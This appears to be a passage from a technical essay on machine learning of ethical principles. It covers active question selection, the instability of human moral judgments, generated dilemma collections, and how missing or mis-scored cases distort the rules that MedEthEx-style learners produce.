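Suppose the learner asks about a pill that would prevent a stroke without making the patient feel any better. All four rules give "try again", so the question is worth 0 bits. But if the ethicist answers "accept", all four rules are wrong. If the learner had started with every rule under which higher stakes never make trying again less justified, it would have had twenty rules for these patients. Ten give "try again" for the stroke pill and ten give "accept", so the same question would have been worth one bit.

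Angluin's framework assumes that the learner's language can express the correct rule. She calls the choice of language crucial, though it isn't the subject of her paper. In Hocquette and Muggleton's experiment, some runs never converged on the right answer. They attribute this to the limit they set on the size of the grammars before learning began, which made the hypothesis space too small. Vijay Keswani and colleagues have run simulations of moral preferences in which assumptions like Angluin's fail.

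A missing feature is harder to fix than a missing rule. Suppose a delirious patient refuses treatment, and the ethicist thinks the worker should accept the refusal if the patient signed a statement against the treatment while he was well. If the encoding has no feature for such statements, every rule gives the same verdict whether or not the patient signed one, so asking about the difference has no value to the learner.

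The Andersons' method for finding missing features relies on someone entering two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts. An active learner that treats every answer as correct will never ask about the second case, because it already has a verdict for those scores from the first. Even a learner that allows for mistakes would probably treat the contradiction as noise. The ethicist could reveal the missing feature by saying "it depends on whether he signed anything", but only if the program allows answers other than "try again" or "accept".

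## Do chosen questions work when people have to answer them?

When people answer the same moral questions repeatedly, they almost never contradict themselves about easy cases but do so fairly often about close ones, which a learner tends to choose. The calculations so far assumed instead that an ethicist has one settled rule and makes any mistakes equally often on every case.

### How often people contradict themselves

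Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repetition harder to notice. They ran two studies, in which 19 and 52 people gave enough answers to analyse.

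Here are two of the repeated pairs from the second study:

| | Easy pair, A | Easy pair, B | Close pair, A | Close pair, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 30 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Normal | Overweight |
| Share of answers | 99% | 1% | 63% | 37% |

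People departed from their own usual choice 1% of the time on the easy pair and 14% of the time on the close pair. Someone who tossed a coin for all twenty presentations would depart from their own majority choice about 41% of the time, so these answers were far from random. Boerstler and colleagues give a range of 10–18% for controversial pairs, but the averages they list for each pair run only from about 10% to 14%. Some people were perfectly consistent on the close pairs, while others split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

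Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when their answer departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either, since both pairs in the table differ in all five features.

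The best predictor of whether a person would change their answer when a pair was repeated was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the features to each person's answers and used it to score both patients. The closer the two scores, the more often that person wavered. This analysis is slightly circular, because the weights came partly from the repeated pairs, and wavering on a pair would make its scores look closer.

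*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, avoids that problem by estimating closeness from the other pairs only. People still changed their answers more often on close decisions. The 404 people analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

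Some of these people may have been changing their minds for good reasons. Many of the more consistent ones relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most. They may have been working out what they thought, or they may have been tired and wanted to finish. Others changed how much weight they gave several features from session to session. The 2025 study acknowledges that choices alone cannot show which changes a learner should follow and which it should ignore.

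When the researchers trained a model on each person's own answers, its prediction error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and weights were both unstable than for people whose answers and weights were both stable. Its predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse the more questions had passed since training.

### Why the most informative case can be the hardest to judge

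As a learner's model of a person improves, the cases it still can't predict are mostly those near the boundary between her two possible verdicts. Her answers to these cases would show exactly where the boundary lies, but they are also the cases she is least sure about.

Unreliable answers can change which question is best. Take the four rules H1 to H4 for patients whose refusal of treatment is not fully autonomous. If the ethicist never makes mistakes, the best first question is about the patient with the facial growth. It is worth 1 bit, compared with 0.81 for a question about a patient facing some harm. Now suppose she finds the growth case hard to judge and the harm case easy, with the same error rates as for the two kidney pairs, 14% and 1%. The growth question is then worth 0.42 bits and the harm question 0.74, so the learner should ask about harm first.

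BALD can make this adjustment if its model of the person includes a higher error rate on close calls, but a learner that only asks about the case nearest its current boundary cannot.

Cases that a program constructs may also make no sense. In 1992, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang trained a neural network to recognise handwritten characters and let it construct its own images for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids that the labellers couldn't recognise as any character.

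Moral cases are less likely to be unreadable, but they can be strange. Boerstler and colleagues filled in most of their pairs of patients at random, using values that allow a patient to gain no years of life from the transplant yet work 50 hours a week after it. Someone judging that patient will probably invent an explanation, and might invent a different one next time. The learner would record both answers as judgments about the same case.

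### Simulated judges who waver

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to test how well chosen questions work when the person answering them is unreliable. Most of the simulated judges gave each feature a weight, added up the weighted features of each option and preferred the option with the higher total. The options had 3 to 15 features, the judges answered 5 to 50 comparisons, and each result is an average over 50 judges.

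The learner also fits a weighted sum. The researchers compared three ways of choosing its questions: at random, by BALD, and by picking the comparison nearest the learner's current boundary. They measured how often the learner's choices matched the judge's on 1,000 new comparisons.

When the judges were perfectly reliable, both active methods beat random questions in every setting. The researchers then introduced three problems. In the first, the judge's weights changed after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some judges narrowed to a single feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. In the second, the learner had the wrong kind of model, because the judge used if-then rules, combined features in ways that a sum can't express, or relied on features the learner couldn't see. In the third, the judge's answers were noisy.

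| Simulated judge | Chosen questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Reliable, fixed weights | Both methods won |
| Weights change early, 5 features | BALD usually won again within 10 to 20 questions of the change |
| Weights change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Both often tied or lost |
| If-then rules, many features | BALD won slightly after 30 questions |
| If-then rules, few features | Both tied or lost |
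| A few interactions between features | Both won after 30 questions |
| Many interactions or many missing features | Roughly tied |
| Mistakes mainly on close calls | BALD won even with a lot of noise, and the nearest-boundary method only with a little |
| Weights vary from one question to the next | Tied, except when the variation was small |

Active methods lost most clearly to random questions when a judge who used many features changed her mind late. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to active methods using earlier answers to choose later questions. If the judge changes after question 30, the learner starts its search near a boundary that no longer exists, and most of its 50 answers end up out of date. Random questions also leave out-of-date answers, but the questions asked after the change don't depend on the old boundary. Smaller changes did much less harm. When judges narrowed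 to their four most important features instead of one, both active methods recovered and beat random questions.

The two kinds of noise had very different effects. In the first, the judge adds up the features correctly, but a random disturbance then affects her answer, so she makes most of her mistakes on close calls. BALD coped well with this noise, probably because its model allows for such mistakes. In the second, she draws slightly different weights before every question, so no single set of weights explains all her answers, and choosing questions carefully gains almost nothing.

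The kidney studies include people who resemble both kinds of judge. Close calls account for much of the wavering, which favours BALD. But the people whose weights kept shifting in the 2025 study look more like the judges for whom chosen questions made no difference. None of the kidney studies used adaptively chosen questions, so they can't show how much BALD would have helped with real participants.

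### What changes for a rule learner

These simulated learners fit weighted sums, which can accommodate a wrong answer with a small change in the weights. A learner that keeps only complete and consistent rules cannot adjust in this way. In the two-question procedure for H1 to H4, one wrong answer always produces the wrong rule. The procedure therefore fails 19% of the time if each answer is wrong 10% of the time, and 26% of the time at the 14% rate for the close kidney pair.

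GenEth would handle a wavering ethicist differently. Suppose she says on Monday that the car should leave a driver alone when he touches the line, and on Thursday that it should take over. GenEth would detect the contradiction. If she has only wavered, she ought to change one of the verdicts. But she may well come up with a feature that distinguishes the two drivers, and the principle would then include a distinction she never had in mind. If this case comes up only once, GenEth fits its rule to whichever answer she gave.

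In the simulation with if-then judges, the judge follows rules and the learner adds up considerations. A rule learner faces the opposite mismatch if the ethicist adds up considerations and the program looks for lower bounds. Keswani and colleagues didn't simulate that combination, so their simulation doesn't settle how well rule learners would do.

The results on missing features apply here directly. The results on the number of features probably do too, which should help the Andersons' programs. MedEthEx has three duties and the driving example has five, which are closer to the numbers of features in the simulations where BALD recovered quickly than in those where it didn't.

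### Chosen moral questions put to people

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct comparison with human participants. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and kept the results of 193 after removing careless responses. Participants compared policies for allocating scarce critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each policy came with figures such as the life-years it would save and the chances of survival in each of six age groups.

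Every participant answered ten chosen questions and ten random ones, and half started with each set. The method for choosing questions looked for the one that would lead to the best guaranteed recommendation, rather than the one that would give the most information. The best guaranteed recommendation is the policy with the highest value to the participant in the worst case compatible with their answers. The program then recommended one policy based on the chosen questions and another based on the random ones, and asked the participant which was better.

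Of the 193 participants, 94 preferred the policy from the chosen questions, 61 preferred the other policy, and 38 were indifferent, in some cases because both sets of questions had led to the same policy. Johnston and colleagues report this as a 21% improvement, which is the difference of 33 people as a share of the 155 who had a preference. The chosen questions gave a better result for about half of all participants and a worse one for about a third.

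This is decent evidence, because the same people answered both sets of questions and gave the final verdict themselves. However, they took an average of 6.5 minutes for all 21 comparisons and the three puzzles in between, or less than 19 seconds per comparison. Each comparison showed 14 figures for each of two policies, so many people probably looked at only a few of the figures. The study tested whether a program could pick a policy that someone likes. Learning a principle that predicts that person's verdicts on new cases is harder, and ten questions may not be enough.

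Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, came closer to the task of choosing among H1 to H4. They wanted to know which of four definitions of fairness best matches people's judgments about prediction algorithms:

- Demographic parity: the algorithm predicts the outcome, such as reoffending, equally often in each group.
- Error parity: it is wrong equally often in each group.
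- False discovery parity: its positive predictions are wrong equally often in each group.
- False negative parity: it misses the same share of true positives in each group.

In each test, participants saw two algorithms' predictions for ten people, along with the true outcomes, and chose which algorithm was more discriminatory. The program selected at most 20 tests per participant from 9,262 possibilities. One hundred people judged predictions of crime, and another hundred judged predictions of skin cancer. The program matched 80% of the first group and 73% of the second to demographic parity with high confidence. It could not confidently match 14% of the first group and 24% of the second to any definition of fairness.

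In simulations by Srivastava and colleagues, about 20 chosen tests were as effective as at least 600 random ones. But the simulated participants followed one of the definitions, and their mistakes matched the program's assumptions. The researchers didn't give the random tests to people, so the advantage with real participants could be a lot smaller.

I also doubt that so many people really think of fairness as demographic parity. It is the only one of the four definitions that participants can apply without checking which predictions were correct, so anyone who hurried would appear to support it. Srivastava and colleagues tested something like this by giving another 20 participants per scenario the relevant figures, already calculated. For crime, 17 of the 20 still matched demographic parity. For skin cancer only 9 did, which is not a majority, although the researchers say the majority result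 held up.

When the researchers replaced demographic parity with other definitions, the program could no longer confidently match most participants to any definition on the list. This result favors the method, because twenty questions, unlike the two-question procedure, provide enough redundancy to show when none of the four definitions fits.

In these studies, people could only compare the options they were given. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model question people in ordinary language, either by asking open-ended questions or by making up revealing edge cases. They tried this on moral reasoning, content recommendation and validating email addresses. In preregistered experiments, the answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote or examples they labelled. In the version published in 2025, Li and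 colleagues add that users found the questioning took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't anticipated.

This last finding may help with missing features, since people who answer in their own words can mention something that the encoding lacks. But a question that makes people think of something new may also change their later judgments, and the learner would then have partly changed the preferences it was trying to learn.

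### Making the answers more reliable

The simplest remedy is to ask again, preferably on another day and with the details in a different order. Suppose the learner asks each question twice, and a third time only if the first two answers differ. If errors are independent and occur 14% of the time, the chance of a wrong final answer falls to about 5%. The two-question procedure for H1 to H4 then fails about 10% of the time instead of 26%.

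With repetition, the learner needs about 4.5 questions on average, slightly more than the 4.3 it would need if it asked in random order and nobody ever made a mistake. Because repetition adds questions, it is best kept for answers that would eliminate many rules. It can't find the "right" answer of someone who is evenly divided, though it does reveal that she is divided. If the answers differ, the learner should also ask why. An ethicist who says "I hadn't thought about his dependents" has changed her mind for a reason, and her later answer should replace the earlier one.

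Asking several people is another way to average out mistakes, but people also disagree with each other. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) reports that, for preferences collected over two weeks, models of individuals predicted choices better than models of groups. A panel of ethicists would reduce the effect of any one member's inconsistency, but would make that inconsistency harder to distinguish from real disagreement between members.

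A "cannot say" button would stop people from guessing. Participants in the kidney studies had to pick a patient, so some may have wavered because they thought either choice was fine. Johnston and colleagues let participants say they were indifferent. Participants did so on 9% of the questions, and more than half never did.

A single "cannot say" button isn't enough for a rule learner. "Both actions are equally good" is a tie, which the learner can use as a negative case in both directions. "It depends" suggests that a feature is missing. "This could never happen" means the learner should discard the case. Recording all three as "cannot say" loses the most useful part of the answer.

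A plausibility filter removes impossible cases before anyone has to judge them. Johnston and colleagues built one into their design by simulating 25 policies with data from British hospitals and asking only about the outcomes those policies produced. If they had combined outcomes freely, they could have described a policy that no hospital can carry out. Questions can also be awkwardly worded, so *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) proposes calculating which abstract question is most informative and having a language model put it into ordinary words.

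The learner can also allow for unreliable answers. Johnston and colleagues' program gives each participant an overall allowance for inconsistency and rules out a set of weights only if its conflicts with the participant's answers exceed that allowance. A rule learner could similarly keep rules that miss one or two cases. Keswani and colleagues suggest counting older answers less, or ignoring the first few, in case people are still working out what they think. They point out that most such fixes require knowing beforehand what sort of unreliability to expect. For example, ignoring early answers would be a mistake with someone who starts out careful and gets tired.

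Finally, the learner can reserve some of its questions for random cases. These don't depend on its current rules, so they can expose errors that its chosen questions would never test for. They also give a fairer estimate of how often its rules are right, because chosen cases include too many close calls. The share of random cases has to be fairly large, since a rule that is wrong in 10% of cases has a 35% chance of passing ten random questions. When a rule fails a random question, the learner should repeat the question before changing the rule, since the ethicist may have answered inconsistently.

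## Can language models write the training cases?

In the systems described so far, a person had to invent each patient or driver, or turn a set of scores into a believable story. Language models can now write thousands of these stories at little cost. But someone the researchers trust must still judge each case, and a rule learner also needs the correct features and degrees. At two minutes per case, an ethicist would need 400 hours to judge the 12,000 dilemmas in one of the collections below.

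Researchers built most of these collections to test or train language models, and they designed none for a rule learner. The collections differ mainly in how researchers varied the cases and what they checked before keeping one.

### Crossing four lists

*Right vs. Right* (2024) describes an early two-step method. The researchers first had GPT-3.5 write scenarios to identify the domains where dilemmas often arise. They then gave a model one domain and one pair of conflicting values at a time and asked for dilemmas that fit both. They ended up with 1,730 dilemmas.

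Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, used four lists instead of two. They wanted hard dilemmas for testing whether a model can predict its own decisions. Their lists contain:

- six moral conflicts, such as truth against harm, or autonomy against paternalism
- five relationships to the person affected, such as stranger, employee or child
- five settings, such as medicine, the workplace or the home
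- five complications, such as a choice that cannot be undone, or a fact that only the decision-maker knows

Taking one item from each list gives 6 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 750 combinations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one two-option dilemma for each. For example, a combination of a conflict between telling the truth and avoiding harm, a vulnerable person, a medical setting and private knowledge could lead to a dilemma about a nurse who has seen a frail patient's test results before the family has.

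The grid spreads the labels evenly, so each moral conflict appears in exactly 125 prompts. An ethicist thinking up cases one by one would be unlikely to achieve this balance. But the labels describe what the researchers asked for, and the published procedure has no step for checking that each story matches its labels. Features outside the four lists, such as a patient's prior consent, appear only if the model happens to add them.

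Neighbouring cells of the grid also don't produce contrasting cases. If the prompt changes from "stranger" to "employee", the model writes a whole new story, so a reader can't tell which of the many differences affected the verdict.

### Keeping the cases that models dispute

Naphade and colleagues then filtered the 750 dilemmas. They asked three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi-K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) for the probability of choosing each option, five times per dilemma, and averaged each model's answers. They kept a dilemma if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' averages, a measure of how far apart probability distributions are, was above 0.2. This left 196 dilemmas.

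These invented examples show what the filter does, with the divergence in bits:

| Probability that each judge chooses option A | Divergence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | No |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | No |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.19 | No |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.48 | Yes |

The divergence is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, the same calculation BALD uses to choose questions. Like BALD, the filter therefore doesn't select dilemmas that leave every judge undecided. But BALD compares models that might describe the person answering, while this filter compares three off-the-shelf language models, one of which also wrote the dilemmas. The models' disagreement may reflect differences in how companies trained them and needn't match anything an ethicist is unsure about.

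The Andersons' consensus filter keeps only the cases on which ethicists agree, whereas Naphade and colleagues' filter discards a case when all three models confidently agree. The MedEthEx case of a patient who refuses a drug for a mild virus is a good training case for the Andersons, but the second filter would discard it if all three models confidently accepted his refusal. The 196 dilemmas that remain have no verdicts, since agreement between two of three models is a poor reason to call an answer correct. Naphade and colleagues don't need verdicts, because they compare a model's prediction with its own later choice, but a rule learner would have no answers to learn from.

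The two filters can work together, because ethicists may well agree about a case that divides language models. A researcher could use models to shortlist disputed cases, then keep those on which several ethicists independently give the same verdict. These cases would have fairly reliable labels, and at least one model would currently get each of them wrong. It is hard to guess how many of the 196 would remain.

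Using models' verdicts as labels would be cheaper, but the verdicts can be unstable. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with each other. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. The debates were deliberate attempts at persuasion, so verdicts should be steadier when a model reads each case in a new conversation. Instability is more of a concern when a researcher puts hundreds of dilemmas to a model in one long conversation.

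### Checking that the duties really conflict

A language model may write a "dilemma" that isn't one, because the person in the story could easily do both things. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind used a logic solver to catch such cases. They wanted dilemmas for training a model to argue about ethics.

They took their material from four novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A language model extracted each dilemma and translated it into three logical statements, a premise P about the situation and two duties, D₁ and D₂. The solver, a program called Z3, then checked three things:

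1. P and D₁ can both be true.
2. P and D₂ can both be true.
3. P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true.

An episode from *Les Misérables* illustrates the check. Jean Valjean, a former convict living under another name, runs a factory that supports a whole town. The police arrest another man in his place. D₁ is that Valjean confesses, D₂ is that he goes on supporting the town, and P is that he can't do so once he has confessed. He can fulfil either duty but not both, so the case passes. Without P, he could do both, and the solver would reject the case.

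Of 185 candidates from the novels, 156 passed. Of 130 dilemmas that a model had invented, 101 passed the same check. In another 20, about 15%, the person could fulfil both duties, so there was no conflict, at least as the model had encoded them. The last nine had faulty encodings, usually because one duty by itself contradicted the premise.

The solver's answer is a proof, so it is much better evidence of a conflict than the opinions of three models. But the proof applies only to the encoding, not to the story. If the language model writes that Valjean can't both confess and support the town, the proof assumes it, though a reader might ask why he couldn't hand the factory over to someone else first.

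Many two-option dilemmas invite that kind of question. For *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), people wrote two further options for each of 164 such dilemmas, one a compromise and the other a way of reframing the problem. These alternatives may not all be good. A third option can distort someone's judgment between the first two, though it doesn't invalidate the comparison. For example, someone may choose "tell the parents" because she imagines telling them gently and asking them not to punish anyone, which is not the action recorded for the learner.

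A more serious limitation for rule learning is that the encoding has no degrees. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out that it treats every duty as a hard constraint, so it can't express that one duty outweighs another. In MedEthEx, for example, the patient with the virus and the patient with the facial growth both present a conflict between doing good and respecting autonomy. The experts accepted the first patient's refusal but not the second's, because much more good was at stake in the second case. Encoded as hard constraints, the two cases could be the same dilemma with opposite answers. The researchers suggest weighting the constraints, though someone would still have to choose the weights.

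### Dilemmas that come with an answer

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) stipulated the verdicts, so they did not have to obtain them. They used the three possible pairs of honesty, justice and autonomy, and listed 20 scenarios by hand, such as family life, healthcare and social media. For each pair and scenario, GPT-4o wrote 200 dilemmas in batches of 20, giving 4,000 per pair and 12,000 in all.

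Each dilemma has two options, each meant to serve a different value. A fixed ranking of the values determines the correct option. If the ranking puts honesty above justice, the honest option is correct in every dilemma between the two, whatever the details.

The labels are easy to produce, but the cases can't teach a learner how to weigh the two values. If someone encoded all 4,000 dilemmas about honesty and justice as duty differentials, the clause Δhonesty ≥ 1 would cover every positive case and no negative one. A single case would be enough to suggest that rule, and none of the other 3,999 would contradict it. An ethicist who values honesty highly would still make exceptions for trivial lies that prevent serious injustice, but this design excludes such cases.

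Even these simple labels needed correction. When Agarwal and Choudhury checked random samples, they found options that didn't match the intended value and pairs with the labels swapped. They then had a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, check the whole set, and it proposed edits to 4,055 of the 12,000 dilemmas (about 34%). Some of these edits only changed the wording or formatting, and the paper doesn't report how many corrected a label.

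One example in the paper is mislabeled. A teenager discovers that a younger sibling has been lying about homework. The story describes the teenager as torn between honesty and being fair to a sibling who is struggling, but the dilemma is labeled as honesty against autonomy. A rule learner given this label would record a violation of autonomy in a story that is mostly about fairness.

### How varied are the dilemmas?

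A model that receives the same prompt a hundred times tends to produce similar stories. To avoid this in *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro for ten dilemmas at a time, 110 times. In each prompt, they included as many earlier dilemmas as would fit and told the model not to repeat their themes. The resulting 1,100 dilemmas range from allocating a hospital's last ventilator to dealing with a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas.

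This method should reduce obvious repetition, but it can't reveal themes the model never produces. It also rules out contrasting cases, which have to repeat an earlier theme. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that the set may not cover the range of real conflicts, that a few prompts have minor syntax errors, and that some scenarios may have been too easy.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared the variety in samples of 25 dilemmas from the novels and 25 generated ones using the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different items a set is equivalent to. With one measure of text similarity, the dilemmas from the novels scored 4.4 and the generated ones 6.5. The generated dilemmas also scored higher with two other similarity measures. Effective rank, another measure of variety, was slightly higher for the novels, but the margins of error overlapped.

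So the generated dilemmas were not obviously narrower than the literary ones. But the literary set was an easy baseline, because nearly half of its candidates came from *Les Misérables*. And the scores measure how similar the texts are, so the same trade-off between honesty and kindness, set once in a hospital and once on a ship, would count as variety even if both stories received identical duty scores.

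In *D2VBench*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) relied more on people. They defined 158 value concepts, and a model listed everyday scenarios and roles for each. A program removed near-duplicates, and the model then wrote a dilemma from the point of view of someone in the scenario, followed by four possible actions. Two people reviewed each case. The final set has 10,000 dilemmas in Chinese.

The reviewers also made the stories more complicated. One story began with a pesticide dealer in northern China whose products were poisoning a river. A reviewer then added a government ban, a father who considers any change a betrayal of the family, and competitors who threaten a boycott. The new version is probably more realistic, but it adds three pressures at once, so a changed verdict wouldn't show which of them mattered.

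Starting from a list of concepts didn't produce an even spread of cases either. Cases about social order make up 58.7% of the set. There are 1,235 about human rights and only 188 about health, which would be a poor balance for training a medical adviser.

Cultural skew is likely in all these collections, though the evidence for it is indirect. Agarwal and Choudhury machine-translated their English dilemmas into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese, and they say this does not adapt the dilemmas to other cultures. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used only nineteenth-century Western novels. Hao and colleagues' data come from a Chinese context, and they decline to draw conclusions about other cultures.

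The closest measurement of narrowness is of how models judge dilemmas rather than how they write them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares people's and models' judgments of 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values mentioned in the models' explanations, but only 35.2% in people's. If models rely on the same few values when they write dilemmas, many features that people care about will rarely appear. Posts from forums like this might be a better source of unexpected features, because the people who wrote them weren't working from a list.

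### Does training on generated dilemmas generalise?

Agarwal and Choudhury got the clearest positive result by training two small Llama models on their generated dilemmas. Before training, the models mostly chose whichever option came first. Afterwards, they gave the stipulated answer in more than 98% of new generated dilemmas and more than 90% of 60 dilemmas written by people.

This suggests that the models learned more than GPT-4o's writing habits. But the human-written test had only 20 dilemmas per pair of values, so one answer changes a pair's score by five percentage points. The writers also followed the same format, with two options that each serve one value. The models had learned to recognise the honest option in unfamiliar prose, which is useful, but the test couldn't show whether they would weigh a small lie against a large injustice.

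Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained a model by having two copies of it with opposing aims negotiate over generated dilemmas. They report that the model became substantially better at resolving conflicts, as judged by another language model. The 100 test conflicts were new but similar in structure to the training set. The researchers say they can't yet separate the effect of the dilemmas from those of the negotiation and the training method.

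De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had less encouraging results. They trained a small model, Gemma 4 4B, on their 156 dilemmas by having it write competing arguments and rewarding the ones that it judged best itself. They then tested it on other moral questions:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
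| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent, but its judgments did not improve. Replacing the literary dilemmas with generated ones gave about the same consistency, but the model sided with the storyteller 4.6 percentage points more often. The researchers don't attribute this increase to the generated dilemmas, because a third version, trained on the novels with a different procedure, also sided with the storyteller more often, and they ran each version only once.

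The reward more likely explains the lack of improvement. The solver had verified that each dilemma contained a conflict, but nobody had supplied the right answer, so training could only reward good arguments, even when they supported the wrong answer.

### Using generated conflicts to test written rules

Generated dilemmas can be useful even without verdicts. AI companies publish specifications that set out how their models should behave, and the principles in them can conflict just as Ross's duties can. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports a search for such conflicts. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and compared the responses of twelve models.

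The models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly. The researchers traced these problems to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to distinguish better responses from worse ones. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which summarizes this work, notes that the problems appeared even among models trained on the same specification.

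Here the disagreement filter suits its purpose, because disagreement shows where the written rule needs work, and its writers can then decide what it should require. The Andersons could similarly look for generated cases in which their principle makes each of two actions preferable to the other. Agreement is weaker evidence that a rule is clear, because twelve models trained on similar text may all fill a gap in the rule the same way.

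### From stories to duty scores

An ILP learner needs numbers as input, so it can't use generated stories until someone encodes them. The logical encoding by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues comes closest to doing this, since it turns a passage of text into a premise and two duties. But it records only which duties are at stake, and the Andersons' learners also need a measure of how much each duty is at stake.

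The solver's results also don't provide an error rate for the encoding. The solver could detect faults in the encodings of nine of the 130 invented dilemmas, but it passes any encoding that is logically sound but misdescribes the story, and nobody counted those.

Small errors could matter a lot. In MedEthEx's cancer case, the experts judged that the patient's refusal was not fully autonomous. A language model might score it as fully autonomous because the patient states it clearly and firmly, which would change the differentials in favour of trying again from (2, 2, −2) to (2, 2, −3).

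With that one-point error, no complete and consistent principle exists. The principle has to accept the religious patient's refusal (−4, −4, 3). Any clause that covers this case also covers accepting the cancer patient's refusal, now (−2, −2, 3), because its values are at least as high on every duty. The search would fail, which would at least reveal that something was wrong.

Other errors would go unnoticed. Suppose the model scored the harm to the cancer patient as severe instead of moderate. His case would become (4, 2, −2), which is consistent with the other three cases. But the four judgments would no longer determine what to do in his actual situation, where treatment prevents moderate harm and brings a moderate benefit.

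Even an accurate encoder would make such errors fairly often. If a model scored each duty correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would have a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of getting all 12 scores right in the four MedEthEx cases. For the six driving cases, with five duties each, the chance would be 21%. A learner that tolerates some wrong cases would help, but Wang and colleagues' learner, which was designed for conflicting examples, lost much of its accuracy when only 1% of the labels were wrong.

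The process could also run in reverse. A program chooses the duty scores first, perhaps by changing one score in an existing case, and a language model writes a story to match. A second model, or preferably a person, then scores the story without seeing the original scores, and the program keeps the story only if the two sets agree. Agarwal and Choudhury's validator performed a simpler version of this check, testing whether each option served the intended value.

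This would catch many stories that changed more than intended, such as the one with an obstacle in the drifting driver's lane. It would miss a feature that has no score, such as the delirious patient's signed statement, because the two sets of scores would still match.

A sensible first experiment would have two ethicists and a language model independently score the same hundred stories. The researchers could then compare how often the model differs from each ethicist with how often the ethicists differ from each other. They should count reversed signs separately from one-point differences, because a reversed sign means the model has misunderstood which action serves the duty. If the ethicists often differ by a point, a more accurate model won't solve the problem, and the scale may need fewer levels.

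## How does a missing case become a blind spot in the learned rule?

A missing case usually gives no warning, because the learner still finds a rule that fits every judgment it was given. A wrong score is easier to notice because it can leave the learner unable to find any rule. MedEthEx, with four patients and eighteen possible situations, is small enough to show the effect of a missing case.

### Removing one patient at a time

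Anderson and colleagues did not report what their program would have learned from fewer cases. The results below come from redoing the search by hand, each time leaving out one patient and the negative case made by swapping his two actions. The search raises as few bounds as possible, each by as little as possible, until a clause covers no negative case. With all four patients, the search reproduces the published clauses exactly, so the other runs are compared with the published principle.

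| Patient left out | Change in the principle | Wrong verdicts, out of 18 | Verdicts in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Religious refusal | Δautonomy ≥ 3 disappears, and the clauses for patients 3 and 4 lose their bound on autonomy | 7 | 0 |
| 2. False rumour | A single clause, Δgood ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2, replaces the last three | 1 | 3 |
| 3. Denial of cancer | The clause on preventing harm disappears, and patient 2's clause loses its bound on harm | 4 | 0 |
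| 4. Facial growth | The clause on significant benefit disappears, and patient 2's clause loses its bound on doing good | 1 | 0 |

Leaving out the religious patient does the most damage by this count. Trying again with him has the differentials (4, 4, −3), and his is the only negative case with an autonomy differential below −2. Without it, either Δharm avoided ≥ 1 or Δgood ≥ 3 is enough for the rule to favor trying again, whatever the autonomy differential. The worker would then try again with seven of the nine kinds of patient whose refusal is fully autonomous, including the religious patient.

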